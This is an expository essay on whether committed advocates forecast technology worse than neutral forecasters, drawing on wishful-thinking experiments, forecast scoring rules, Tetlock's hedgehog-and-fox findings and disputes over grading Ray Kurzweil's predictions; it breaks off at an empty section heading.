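# Do committed advocates forecast technology worse than neutral forecasters?

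## What counts as commitment, and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means estimating whether, and when, a technology will reach a stated level of performance, price or use. Governments use these estimates when they plan power grids, fund research or write safety rules. Many of the estimates come from companies that sell the technology, campaigners for or against it, and writers known for a single view of it, all of whom have a stake in the answer. A *committed* forecaster has money, employment, a reputation or a cause that depends on one answer before anyone knows the outcome. A *neutral* forecaster has no known stake.

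Suppose a minister wants to know when meat grown from animal cells will cost less than chicken. An animal-welfare campaigner says 2032, and the head of a company that grows such meat says 2030. A forecaster who does well in prediction tournaments, but had not thought about the subject until last week, says some time after 2045. The minister might discard the two earlier dates because both people want this to happen, but that would also discard what the company head knows from seeing the production costs and what the campaigner has learned from following the field for fifteen years. It is more useful to compare how people in each position have done on earlier questions whose answers are now known. That comparison requires a definition of commitment that does not depend on who turned out to be right, and a way to score forecasts.

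### Kinds of commitment

Commitment takes at least four forms. A forecaster can have a financial stake, work for an organisation with an interest in the answer, be publicly known for a thesis, or belong to a movement. Many advocates combine several of these. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* describes a comparable 2022 framework for conflicts of interest in health research, which separates financial, intellectual and personal interests and adds those a person acquires through an institution.

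Forecasters with a financial stake may predict an early date to attract investors, but the stake may also change what they sincerely believe. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, tested this on 145 Oxford students, who looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. Students were randomly assigned to be "Farmers", who earned more if the price ended high, or "Bakers", who earned more if it ended low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Both groups saw the same charts, yet the Farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. Raising the top accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not shrink the gap. It was wider on the charts that left students most uncertain, and wider among the more confident students. The gap was modest, at under 4% of the scale, but the students could earn at most £12 from the price itself. They also had no private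 information about wheat, whereas investors have often studied what they bought.

An employee's forecast may not be the employee's own opinion. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), note that departments which fund science may have reason to present their bets favorably, and that professional obligations can keep experts from saying what they think. Employees also have access to inside information. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared managers' forecasts of their own companies' annual earnings with those of outside analysts. Managers did better when results depended on decisions that outsiders could not easily anticipate, such as when the company had unusually high inventories or idle capacity, while analysts did better when earnings moved with GDP or energy costs. If the pattern carries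 over to technology, a company head's forecast of when a prototype will leave the laboratory deserves more attention than the same person's forecast of when the whole market will switch.

Someone known for a public thesis loses face by abandoning it, and the work of defending it can also shift their beliefs. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at international competitions where each team argues a randomly chosen side after 15 minutes of preparation. At the start of the tournaments, debaters who would later argue opposite sides gave the same answers to factual questions about the topics. After preparing, each side gave more credence to the facts that suited it, and the gap between them was 7 percentage points. An hour of hearing the opposing case narrowed the gap only to about 5 points, and a tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy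 made no measurable difference. The gap arose partly because debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side. This makes experts with a thesis harder to judge, because they may have spent the years of reading that gave them knowledge outsiders lack looking for support for one side.

Members of a movement often have no money at stake in an outcome, but their friendships and sense of identity are tied to it. Sports fans are a reasonable proxy for them, and both groups include people who follow their subject closely when few others do. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 American football fans to pick the winner of one game, which involved either their favourite team or two teams they felt neutral about. Of the partisans, 78.4% picked their own team. Some of that was sound judgment, since more than half of them supported the stronger side, but fans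 of the weaker side were also much less likely than neutral fans to pick the stronger one. The share picking their own team was 81.0% among partisans offered $5 for a correct answer and 75.7% among those offered $50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A stake in a technology can bias a forecast towards either an early or a late date. A campaigner who fears the technology may win attention by saying it will arrive soon, while a company whose business it threatens would rather say it is far off.

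Cause and effect are also hard to separate outside the laboratory. People found companies and join causes because they already expect a technology to succeed, so a gap between advocates' forecasts and everyone else's does not prove that commitment biased anyone's judgment. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the research on wishful thinking and found limited evidence that desire alone produces optimism. The three experiments above came later and strengthen the case, though all of them used small stakes and short horizons. Field evidence from medicine is weaker. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review that found a relative risk of 1.26 for favourable recommendations when there were conflicts of interest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69, which is consistent with no effect.

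### Neutral forecasters, superforecasters and domain experts

The best-documented generalist forecasters came out of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Tetlock and Gardner recount that tens of thousands of people put probabilities on about 500 questions of interest to intelligence analysts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, called the most accurate forecasters *superforecasters*. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that they were the top 2% of participants and typically stayed there. Their record is mostly on questions that came due within months. A *domain expert*, by contrast, is a specialist in the field a question is about, such as an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus, and may or may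 not be committed.

The evidence that superforecasters outperform experts is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. One widely repeated claim is that the best amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Leech and Yagudin traced it to an unpublished study that had pooled the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. When both groups' forecasts were pooled the same way, the advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, says it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. According to the Institute for Progress article, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert on 217 questions about infectious disease, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best.

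No one is perfectly neutral, either. Tetlock and Gardner write that many superforecasters hold strong opinions but stand out for their ability to set them aside for a while. Generalists tend to start from a *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. This works well for elections because there have been many of them. A new technology has few obvious precedents, and forecasters' prior beliefs influence which one they choose. Someone who compares cultivated meat to margarine will expect something different from someone who compares it to nuclear fusion. Official agencies have nothing to sell, but they have mandates and answer to the governments that fund them.

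Neutrality doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Schwardmann and colleagues also questioned the debate adjudicators, who on average gave a 54.6% probability to the facts that favoured the proposition. The two teams averaged 51.5% and 60.5%. Across the tournaments, the correct answer favoured the proposition about 47% of the time, so the side that averaged 51.5% was closer to the truth, on average, than the adjudicators.

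### Brier score, logarithmic score and calibration

A question *resolves* when its outcome becomes known, and scoring can then begin. The most common measure is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. If *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some works, such as *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better.

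In a hypothetical case, a bold forecaster gives a 90% chance that a battery's price will fall below a certain level by 2030, and a cautious forecaster gives a 60% chance.

| | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Cautious (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

If the price falls, the bold forecaster wins by 0.15 on the Brier score. If it does not, the bold forecaster loses by 0.45. A single hit is therefore poor evidence of skill. Suppose both give the same answers to ten such questions. If nine of the events happen, the bold forecaster averages 0.09 and the cautious one 0.18. If six happen, the averages are 0.33 and 0.24, and the bold forecaster would have done better by saying 50% every time. The bold forecaster gets the better Brier score only if more than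 75% of the events happen, and the better logarithmic score only if more than about 77% do. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme errors much more heavily. As *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out, a forecaster who is totally certain and wrong receives an infinite penalty.

Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the event has probability *q* and reports *p* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest at *p* = *q*. The absolute difference between *p* and *y* is not a proper score, because someone who believes 60% would get the lowest expected score by reporting 100%.

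Forecasts of dates can be scored the same way. A forecaster can give the probability that the event will have happened by each successive year, and the continuous ranked probability score adds up the squared gaps between those probabilities and the outcome, which is 0 for years before the event and 1 from then on.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. It is only part of accuracy, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell which events will happen. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored this other ability separately, as discrimination.

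Calibration can reveal errors that a whole crowd shares. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied 202 forecasters on Metaculus, a public platform where people compete mostly for reputation points. When an event had a fixed date, as elections do, forecasts of 25% came true 23.2% of the time. When it could happen at any moment before a deadline, they came true only 17.1% of the time. Hoga and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience. The platform awards points as soon as an event occurs, so forecasters who prefer early rewards have a reason to overstate the chance of an early event. The difference remained when they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question. Questions about new technology usually involve a deadline rather than a fixed date, so even a crowd with no stake in the technology may expect it too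 soon.

### Predictions in prose

A statement such as "cultivated meat could soon be cheaper than chicken" can't be scored this way because, as Tetlock and Gardner observe, "could" may mean 1% or 99%. They contrast the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, whose decades of commentary don't reveal how good a forecaster he is, with Bill Flack, a retired hydrologist in Nebraska and a superforecaster whose record on a great many questions can be checked.

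Vague wording misleads even careful readers. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, took that to mean about 65%, while members of its board gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to an account reproduced in Collins (2018), *How likely is "likely"?*. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how, ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement, but the officer who wrote the phrase meant "not too good". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, found that accuracy consistently fell when they converted the numbers in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into common verbal categories.

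Old technology forecasts have the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) contrasts a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check against the statistics, with a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year, which is too vague for anyone to say what would have counted. Even the checkable forecasts usually lack a stated confidence, and a forecaster who gets half of a list right was badly overconfident if 90% sure of each item but well calibrated if 50% sure. A prediction without a date is even harder to score, because its author can always ask for more time. Forecasters' memories can't reliably supply the missing details. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities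 to what happened than they had.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of committed and neutral forecasters is fair when both groups give probabilities for the same questions on the same date, and someone records each forecaster as committed or neutral before the outcome is known.

Advocates and neutral forecasters have to answer the same questions because questions vary so much in difficulty. People who forecast the weather may earn better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters without being any better at forecasting. Choosing the questions after the outcomes are known is just as bad. A forecaster who always predicts a crash looks brilliant if people check forecasts only after crashes. Hoga and Lehmann discuss this problem as the forecaster's dilemma. Comparing one advocate with the pooled answer of a hundred neutral forecasters also measures the effect of pooling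 as much as the effect of neutrality.

The date of a forecast matters because people who answer later have more information. Scoring too early can also bias the results. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled as "yes" as soon as it happens, but it can't be settled as "no" until 2040. Counting only the settled answers before then makes people who expected early arrival look more accurate than they are. Hoga and Lehmann avoided this bias by counting only questions whose deadlines had passed.

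If an advocate stated no probabilities, a historian has to guess how sure they were, and the score then depends partly on that guess. Hindsight also distorts judgments of commitment, because people remember an enthusiast as a zealot if the technology failed and as an expert who saw it coming if it succeeded. Judging commitment by dated evidence, such as a shareholding, an employer, a published manifesto or a membership, guards against this.

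Little evidence comes close to meeting these conditions. Muehlhauser searched for a large, varied set of long-range forecasts (ten or more years ahead) without the usual defects and found none. He said Tetlock's studies perhaps came closest.

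## Political experts scored over twenty years

Tetlock's study meets several of these conditions. From the mid-1980s, he asked political experts of many persuasions to put probabilities on future events, then waited to see which events occurred. He published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

Tetlock got the idea during the Cold War. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he was 30 and the youngest member of a committee discussing Soviet intentions when he noticed that the renowned experts flatly contradicted one another and that counterarguments did little to change their minds. Then Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms that neither liberals nor conservatives had expected. Liberals had feared that President Reagan's hard line would push the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, and conservatives had thought the Soviet system could not change. Yet almost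 everyone felt vindicated, as Tetlock recalls in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. Conservatives, for instance, now said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to reform.

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and promised them anonymity. They averaged more than 12 years of experience, and most had a doctorate. A typical question offered three outcomes. For example, a government could lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes, as Collins explains.

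Over about twenty years this produced 82,361 probability estimates. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports some 28,000 predictions, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) about 29,000. The totals probably differ because the 82,361 figure counts the probability of each of the three outcomes separately. Tetlock's interviewers noted in WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* that experts answered questions both inside and outside their specialties. Tetlock could therefore also compare specialists with "dilettantes", his word for educated professionals forecasting in someone else's field.

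### Experts against simple methods

Tetlock's lowest benchmark was an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. The average expert did only slightly better than the chimp, and slightly worse than the simple rule of predicting that recent trends would continue. Formal statistical models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, did far better than both the average expert and the simple rule. The models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

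Specialists did about as well as dilettantes, and neither years of experience nor access to classified information made a significant difference. The experts were also too sure of themselves. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not, according to a review of *Superforecasting* in the Iowa City Public Library's catalogue. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives the example of Tetlock asking Soviet specialists in 1988 whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. Across all the forecasts, experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time.

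The comparison with the chimp is harsher on the experts than it looks. Caplan, as relayed by Collins, points out that the chimp benefits from hard questions and from sensibly chosen answer ranges. It can't predict that GDP will grow by a million per cent, because that isn't an option. Berkeley undergraduates, whom Tetlock used as a stand-in for unsophisticated forecasters, did much worse than the experts. But Caplan's objection doesn't excuse the experts' results against trend extrapolation, because Tetlock tested the extrapolation rule on the same questions and answer ranges.

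### Hedgehogs and foxes

Some experts did consistently better than others, and Tetlock found that the best predictor was how they reasoned. He called experts *hedgehogs* if they applied one theory across many subjects and forecast with confidence. *Foxes* combined ideas from several traditions, doubted grand theories and qualified their forecasts. He borrowed the labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: "the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing."

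Tetlock measured the difference with a questionnaire about thinking habits. Among other things, experts placed themselves on Berlin's scale and said whether they found it annoying to listen to people who could not make up their minds. He combined the answers into a single scale, so "hedgehog" and "fox" are the two ends of a range and most people fall somewhere between. The experts' written reasoning provided a second measure. Hedgehogs gave many arguments for one conclusion and were more likely to write "moreover", while foxes qualified their arguments with "however" and "although".

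*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces the scores from the book on a combined measure of accuracy, where higher is better and the average expert scores zero:

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of trends | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of trends | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Chimp (equal chances) | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
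| Base rates from the recent past | −0.025 to −0.045 |

The hedgehogs scored worse than the chimp, but the gap between the foxes and the formal models was wider than the gap between the hedgehogs and the foxes. Anyone with a usable statistical model would therefore have gained more by consulting it than by choosing foxes over hedgehogs. As the bottom row shows, generalists who start from base rates can do worse than they would with no information if those rates come from the wrong period.

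According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the hedgehogs' main fault was predicting too much change. All the experts did this to some extent, specialists more than dilettantes, but foxes were more willing to predict little or no change.

Better-known experts also tended to make poorer forecasts. In a passage of the book that Stafforini quotes in *Balance foxes and hedgehogs*, Tetlock reports that experts who weighed both sides of an argument were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Both correlations are modest, and Tetlock thought that causation ran both ways because the media and confident experts seek each other out. Still, public prominence is one of the few things he measured that resembles a stake, because a well-known expert has a reputation to protect.

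### Extreme views

The study has no category for committed forecasters, so the closest match is experts with extreme views. Tetlock placed his experts on three scales: left to right; "realists", who think that states mostly pursue power, to "idealists", who expect more from cooperation; and "doomsters", who are pessimistic about humanity's prospects, to "boomsters", who are optimistic. Neither of the first two scales predicted accuracy. For the third, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* mentions a weak but statistically significant effect, while a summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, says that optimists and pessimists did equally well.

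How extreme the experts' views were mattered more to their accuracy than which way they leaned. On all three scales, moderates forecast somewhat better than extremists. Nearly all of this difference came from the hedgehogs. Extreme foxes did about as well as moderate foxes, or slightly better by LeCompte's account, but extreme hedgehogs did far worse than moderate hedgehogs. Neither review gives the size of that gap.

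Hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own field than outside it, while foxes forecast better inside theirs. The hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own field were especially weak. LeCompte gives two possible reasons for the hedgehogs' results. A rigid theory goes further wrong the further ahead someone projects it, and people who know more may become less flexible, perhaps because they have more material to defend their theory with.

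If this holds for technology, an advocate with one big idea, deep knowledge of the field and a forecast for twenty years ahead has all of these risk factors. An advocate who holds an equally strong view but keeps looking for reasons to doubt it does not have them all. Among the extreme hedgehogs, optimists and pessimists both expected too much change, the optimists for the better and the pessimists for the worse. For the same reason, a technology's promoters and the campaigners who fear it could both forecast its effects too early.

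Averaging removed much of the hedgehogs' disadvantage. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was nearly as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Collins explains that the hedgehogs' extreme errors pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out. This requires hedgehogs with opposing views, so averaging the forecasts of ten companies that sell the same product would preserve any error they share.

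### How experts reacted to being wrong

Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their minds by the right amount. He asked experts how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation were correct, and how likely it would be if a rival view were. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, can then be used to calculate how confident each expert should be once the outcome is known.

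Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory on which a government has a 90% chance of surviving. On the rival theory the chance is 30%. The expert's forecast should allow for both:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

In practice, Tetlock's experts nearly always forecast as though their own theory were certainly right, which here would mean saying 90%. Now suppose the government falls. The expert's confidence in the theory should drop to

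(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

That is a fall of about 44 percentage points. When their forecasts were wrong, foxes changed their confidence by 59% of the amount Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In this example, the fox would end up 54% sure of the theory and the hedgehog 72%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. When their forecasts were right, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%. Someone who learns as much more from successes than from failures as the hedgehogs did can become more confident in a theory even when half their forecasts are wrong.

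Experts who had been wrong had plenty of explanations. LeCompte lists seven from the book. Experts said that:

- the question had been a flawed test of their view;
- an unlikely outside shock had intervened;
- it had been a close call;
- they were right but the timing was off;
- nobody can predict politics anyway;
- it had been the right mistake to make;
- they had been unlucky.

Those who had expected the Soviet Union to survive said the 1991 coup against Gorbachev could have saved it. Tetlock saw the same habits in the debate over Iraq while he was finishing the book. The book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes supporters of the 2003 invasion who answered the failure to find weapons of mass destruction by asking for patience or saying it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein.

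Any of these explanations may be true in a particular case. A coup that nearly succeeds, for example, is evidence that the outcome was uncertain. But close calls should be about as common among correct forecasts as among wrong ones, so experts who had been right should sometimes have admitted that they were almost wrong. Caplan points out in *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* that they very rarely did. Experts also seldom excused their rivals' failed predictions in the same way.

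Tetlock then rescored the forecasts to allow for the experts' excuses. Partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but it closed the gap with the foxes only when he made the credit implausibly large. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups. Extra points for bold predictions that came true did not make up for the bold ones that failed, and the hedgehogs still trailed when he treated some errors as prudent. Some of them objected that the questions covered too short a period for the great trends they saw to become visible. Collins notes that the hedgehogs believed in very different trends, so only a few of them could be right.

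"Wrong only on timing" is an especially weak defence for a technology forecast. If someone predicts that a machine will be on sale by 2030 and it goes on sale in 2045, people who planned for 2030 have lost fifteen years, even if the basic idea was sound.

### Open-mindedness in the Good Judgment Project

Tetlock studied thinking style again in the tournaments of 2011 to 2015, this time with thousands of volunteers, and the results were similar. Tetlock and Gardner report that forecasters did quite a bit better if they scored high on active open-mindedness, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view, and on need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking. Accuracy again had little to do with ideology, though superforecasters were slightly more moderate than other people.

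These tournaments covered a narrow range of questions. The organisers set short deadlines and, as AI Impacts notes, chose questions to which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. That excludes most outcomes that nearly everyone considers impossible, which are the ones where an unpopular conviction might lead to a better forecast.

In the earlier study, Tetlock also found a weakness in open-mindedness. He asked experts how likely Quebec was to leave Canada, then had them break the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the state of the economy. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes. After the experts had scaled their numbers back to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs, who had mostly dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories. A neutral but receptive reader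 of an advocate's detailed story about the future could likewise give it too high a probability.

### Carrying the result over to technology

Technology played little part in Tetlock's early work. He came to it later, in a tournament on existential risk that *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. The book's questions were about elections, economies and wars, where "more of the same" is often a good guess and the hedgehogs did much worse because they predicted too much change. Some technologies, however, change steadily. If a product's price has been falling by 15% a year, extrapolation predicts that it will halve in a little over four years, and a forecaster who expects the price to stay the same is predicting a break from the trend. The case for extrapolation probably applies to technology better than the case for expecting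 little change.

Specialists may also do better on slow-moving subjects with a technical side. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a commentary, reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on the 25-year nuclear forecasts. On this scale, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that a forecaster gave every event that happened a higher probability than any that did not. The specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. These results are some reason not to discount long-range forecasts from people who know a technology well, although the commentary suggests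 that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good.

A bigger difficulty is that the book measured how experts think, not what they stand to gain. A company head whose fortune depends on one product may still reason like a fox. The experts were anonymous and had little to gain or lose from their answers, so their errors probably reflect what they believed, whereas an advocate speaking in public may also exaggerate on purpose. Some hedgehogs did tell Tetlock that they were in the business of influencing people and that accuracy was beside the point. LeCompte reports that this motive had no apparent connection with either thinking style or accuracy, but that is weak evidence about people whose salaries depend on the answer. Economist Robin Hanson grants in *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) that Tetlock's data are far from universal, but he finds it suspicious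 that the hedgehogs' defenders showed no interest in helping to design a better test.

Hedgehogs do sometimes foresee events that others miss. In his 2007 talk, Tetlock credited them with predicting civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. They also predicted a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened by then. Whether such forecasters are worth hearing depends on how much the listener must do in response to a warning. A government can tolerate many false alarms if looking into each one takes a week and a small budget, but very few if it has to rebuild its power grid each time.

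People with a strong thesis can also be useful without being accurate. Thomas Friedman's columns may not show how well he forecasts, but Tetlock and Gardner found good questions in them. Before the invasion of Iraq, he asked whether Iraq was the way it was because of Saddam Hussein, or Saddam was the way he was because of Iraq. The answer bore directly on what would happen once Saddam was gone, and Tetlock and Gardner say they would have wanted the question in a forecasting tournament at the time. They have since turned some of Friedman's other ideas into tournament questions.

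## Ray Kurzweil, Paul Ehrlich and other public futurists

Tetlock wrote the questions for his experts and scored their answers. Public futurists, who write books and give lectures about the world decades ahead, choose their own questions and often grade the results too. They are committed forecasters, since their income and reputation depend on seeming to know what is coming. Their books contain hundreds of technology predictions that are now old enough to check, but people who have checked the same futurist's predictions have reached very different scores.

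### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition, is the best-documented case. His central idea, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns", is that measures of information technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, grow exponentially because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He argues that when one approach reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, another replaces it. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he used this idea to predict what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

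By the first of those dates, Kurzweil had a business interest in having been right. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Singularity University, which he founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course on exponential technologies.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books and judged 115 of them entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or so. Together, the two categories made up 86% of the predictions. In another count of the same book, which IEEE Spectrum reproduces, he had found only 108 predictions and put 102 of them in those two categories.

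Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to avoid relying on a single grader. They rated each of Kurzweil's statements as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they could not decide. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results for his predictions for 2009, from nine volunteers and from a separate online group, who were harsher. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers rate the predictions for 2019. The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of several well-known futurists in 2022.

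| Grader | Predictions graded | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Online volunteer group | from the same book, for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

The volunteers' figures combine "true" and "weakly true". Counting only "true" lowers the nine volunteers' figure to 27% and the figure for 2019 to 12%. About half of all ratings for 2019 were a plain "false", compared with about a third for 2009.

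The 86% and 7% figures cover different sets of predictions. Diamandis repeated the 86% figure in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, and Luu graded that list. The list includes some predictions from an earlier book and dozens for 2019, which Armstrong's volunteers also rated worse than those for 2009. Part of the gap therefore comes from the choice of predictions, and the rest from how the graders read them.

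One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was that "cables are disappearing", with mice, displays, printers and keyboards all communicating wirelessly. Kurzweil marked it correct and pointed out that he hadn't said the cables would be gone. Armstrong, who graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself, noticed that his office was full of cables but graded it "weakly true" because wireless parts had become more common. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. The three hardly disagreed about the facts, but Kurzweil graded the direction of the trend while Luu graded how far it had gone.

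Kurzweil also predicted that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. He marked this correct because some American soldiers had them and a few companies sold them. Luu marked it wrong because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so predicting such limited use showed no foresight. Kurzweil has the better case on the literal wording, but if that is all the prediction meant, readers in 1999 could learn almost nothing from it.

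In a third, much clearer prediction, Kurzweil wrote that people would create most text by dictating to a computer, which would be more accurate than a human transcriber. Armstrong called this false. Kurzweil conceded that most text was not dictated, but he rated himself "partially correct" because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. The app came from Nuance, which he described as his first major company under a new name.

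Strict grading can also distort a forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second, and by 2009 a $500 graphics card came close to that. Luu accepted that the prediction was technically true but classed it as undefined because peak speed is a poor measure of what a computer can do, so a success on Kurzweil's central theme didn't count. Including the borderline cases raises Luu's score for him to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

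Kurzweil counts some predictions as essentially correct even if they come true a few years late. He predicted that by 2009 the top supercomputers would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. The IBM machine he cited as already running performed a little over one quadrillion, but he graded himself "essentially correct" because IBM was building a faster one that would start work in 2012. He argued that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, so a miss of a few years supports his view of the future. He made the same argument about his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a human. If one passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but still consider his vision essentially correct. Many of Tetlock's experts also said they had been wrong only on timing.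 Armstrong's volunteers allowed for some lateness by accepting anything that had come true by 2011, but the score they gave Kurzweil was still only half the one he gave himself.

Even the number of predictions is a matter of judgment. Armstrong first counted 63 paragraphs in the chapter on 2009 and later split them into 172 statements. One volunteer recalled marking "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false, and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. Kurzweil thus got one out of two for a forecast that had failed. Splitting can also lower his score. The volunteers unanimously marked five of the predictions for 2019 as false, and all five were about lifelike virtual presence, so one mistake counted five times.

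The choice of average also affects the result. Luu objected that Armstrong had added up all the ratings even though volunteers could skip questions. Luu took the mean rating for each prediction instead and found that only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 rounded to "true". Someone else then removed the nine volunteers with the largest gaps in their answers and again got 3 true predictions using the mean, but 6 using the median and 14 using the most common rating.

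Most of Kurzweil's misses came from expecting things too soon. In 2001 he wrote that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the annual gain at the time at "almost a half a year", but Luu puts it at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. There are exceptions, such as his prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware or biology. Some of his software predictions for 2019 also came true, but late. In 2022 Luu still called machine translation comically bad, which would not be a fair description now.

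### How futurists grade themselves

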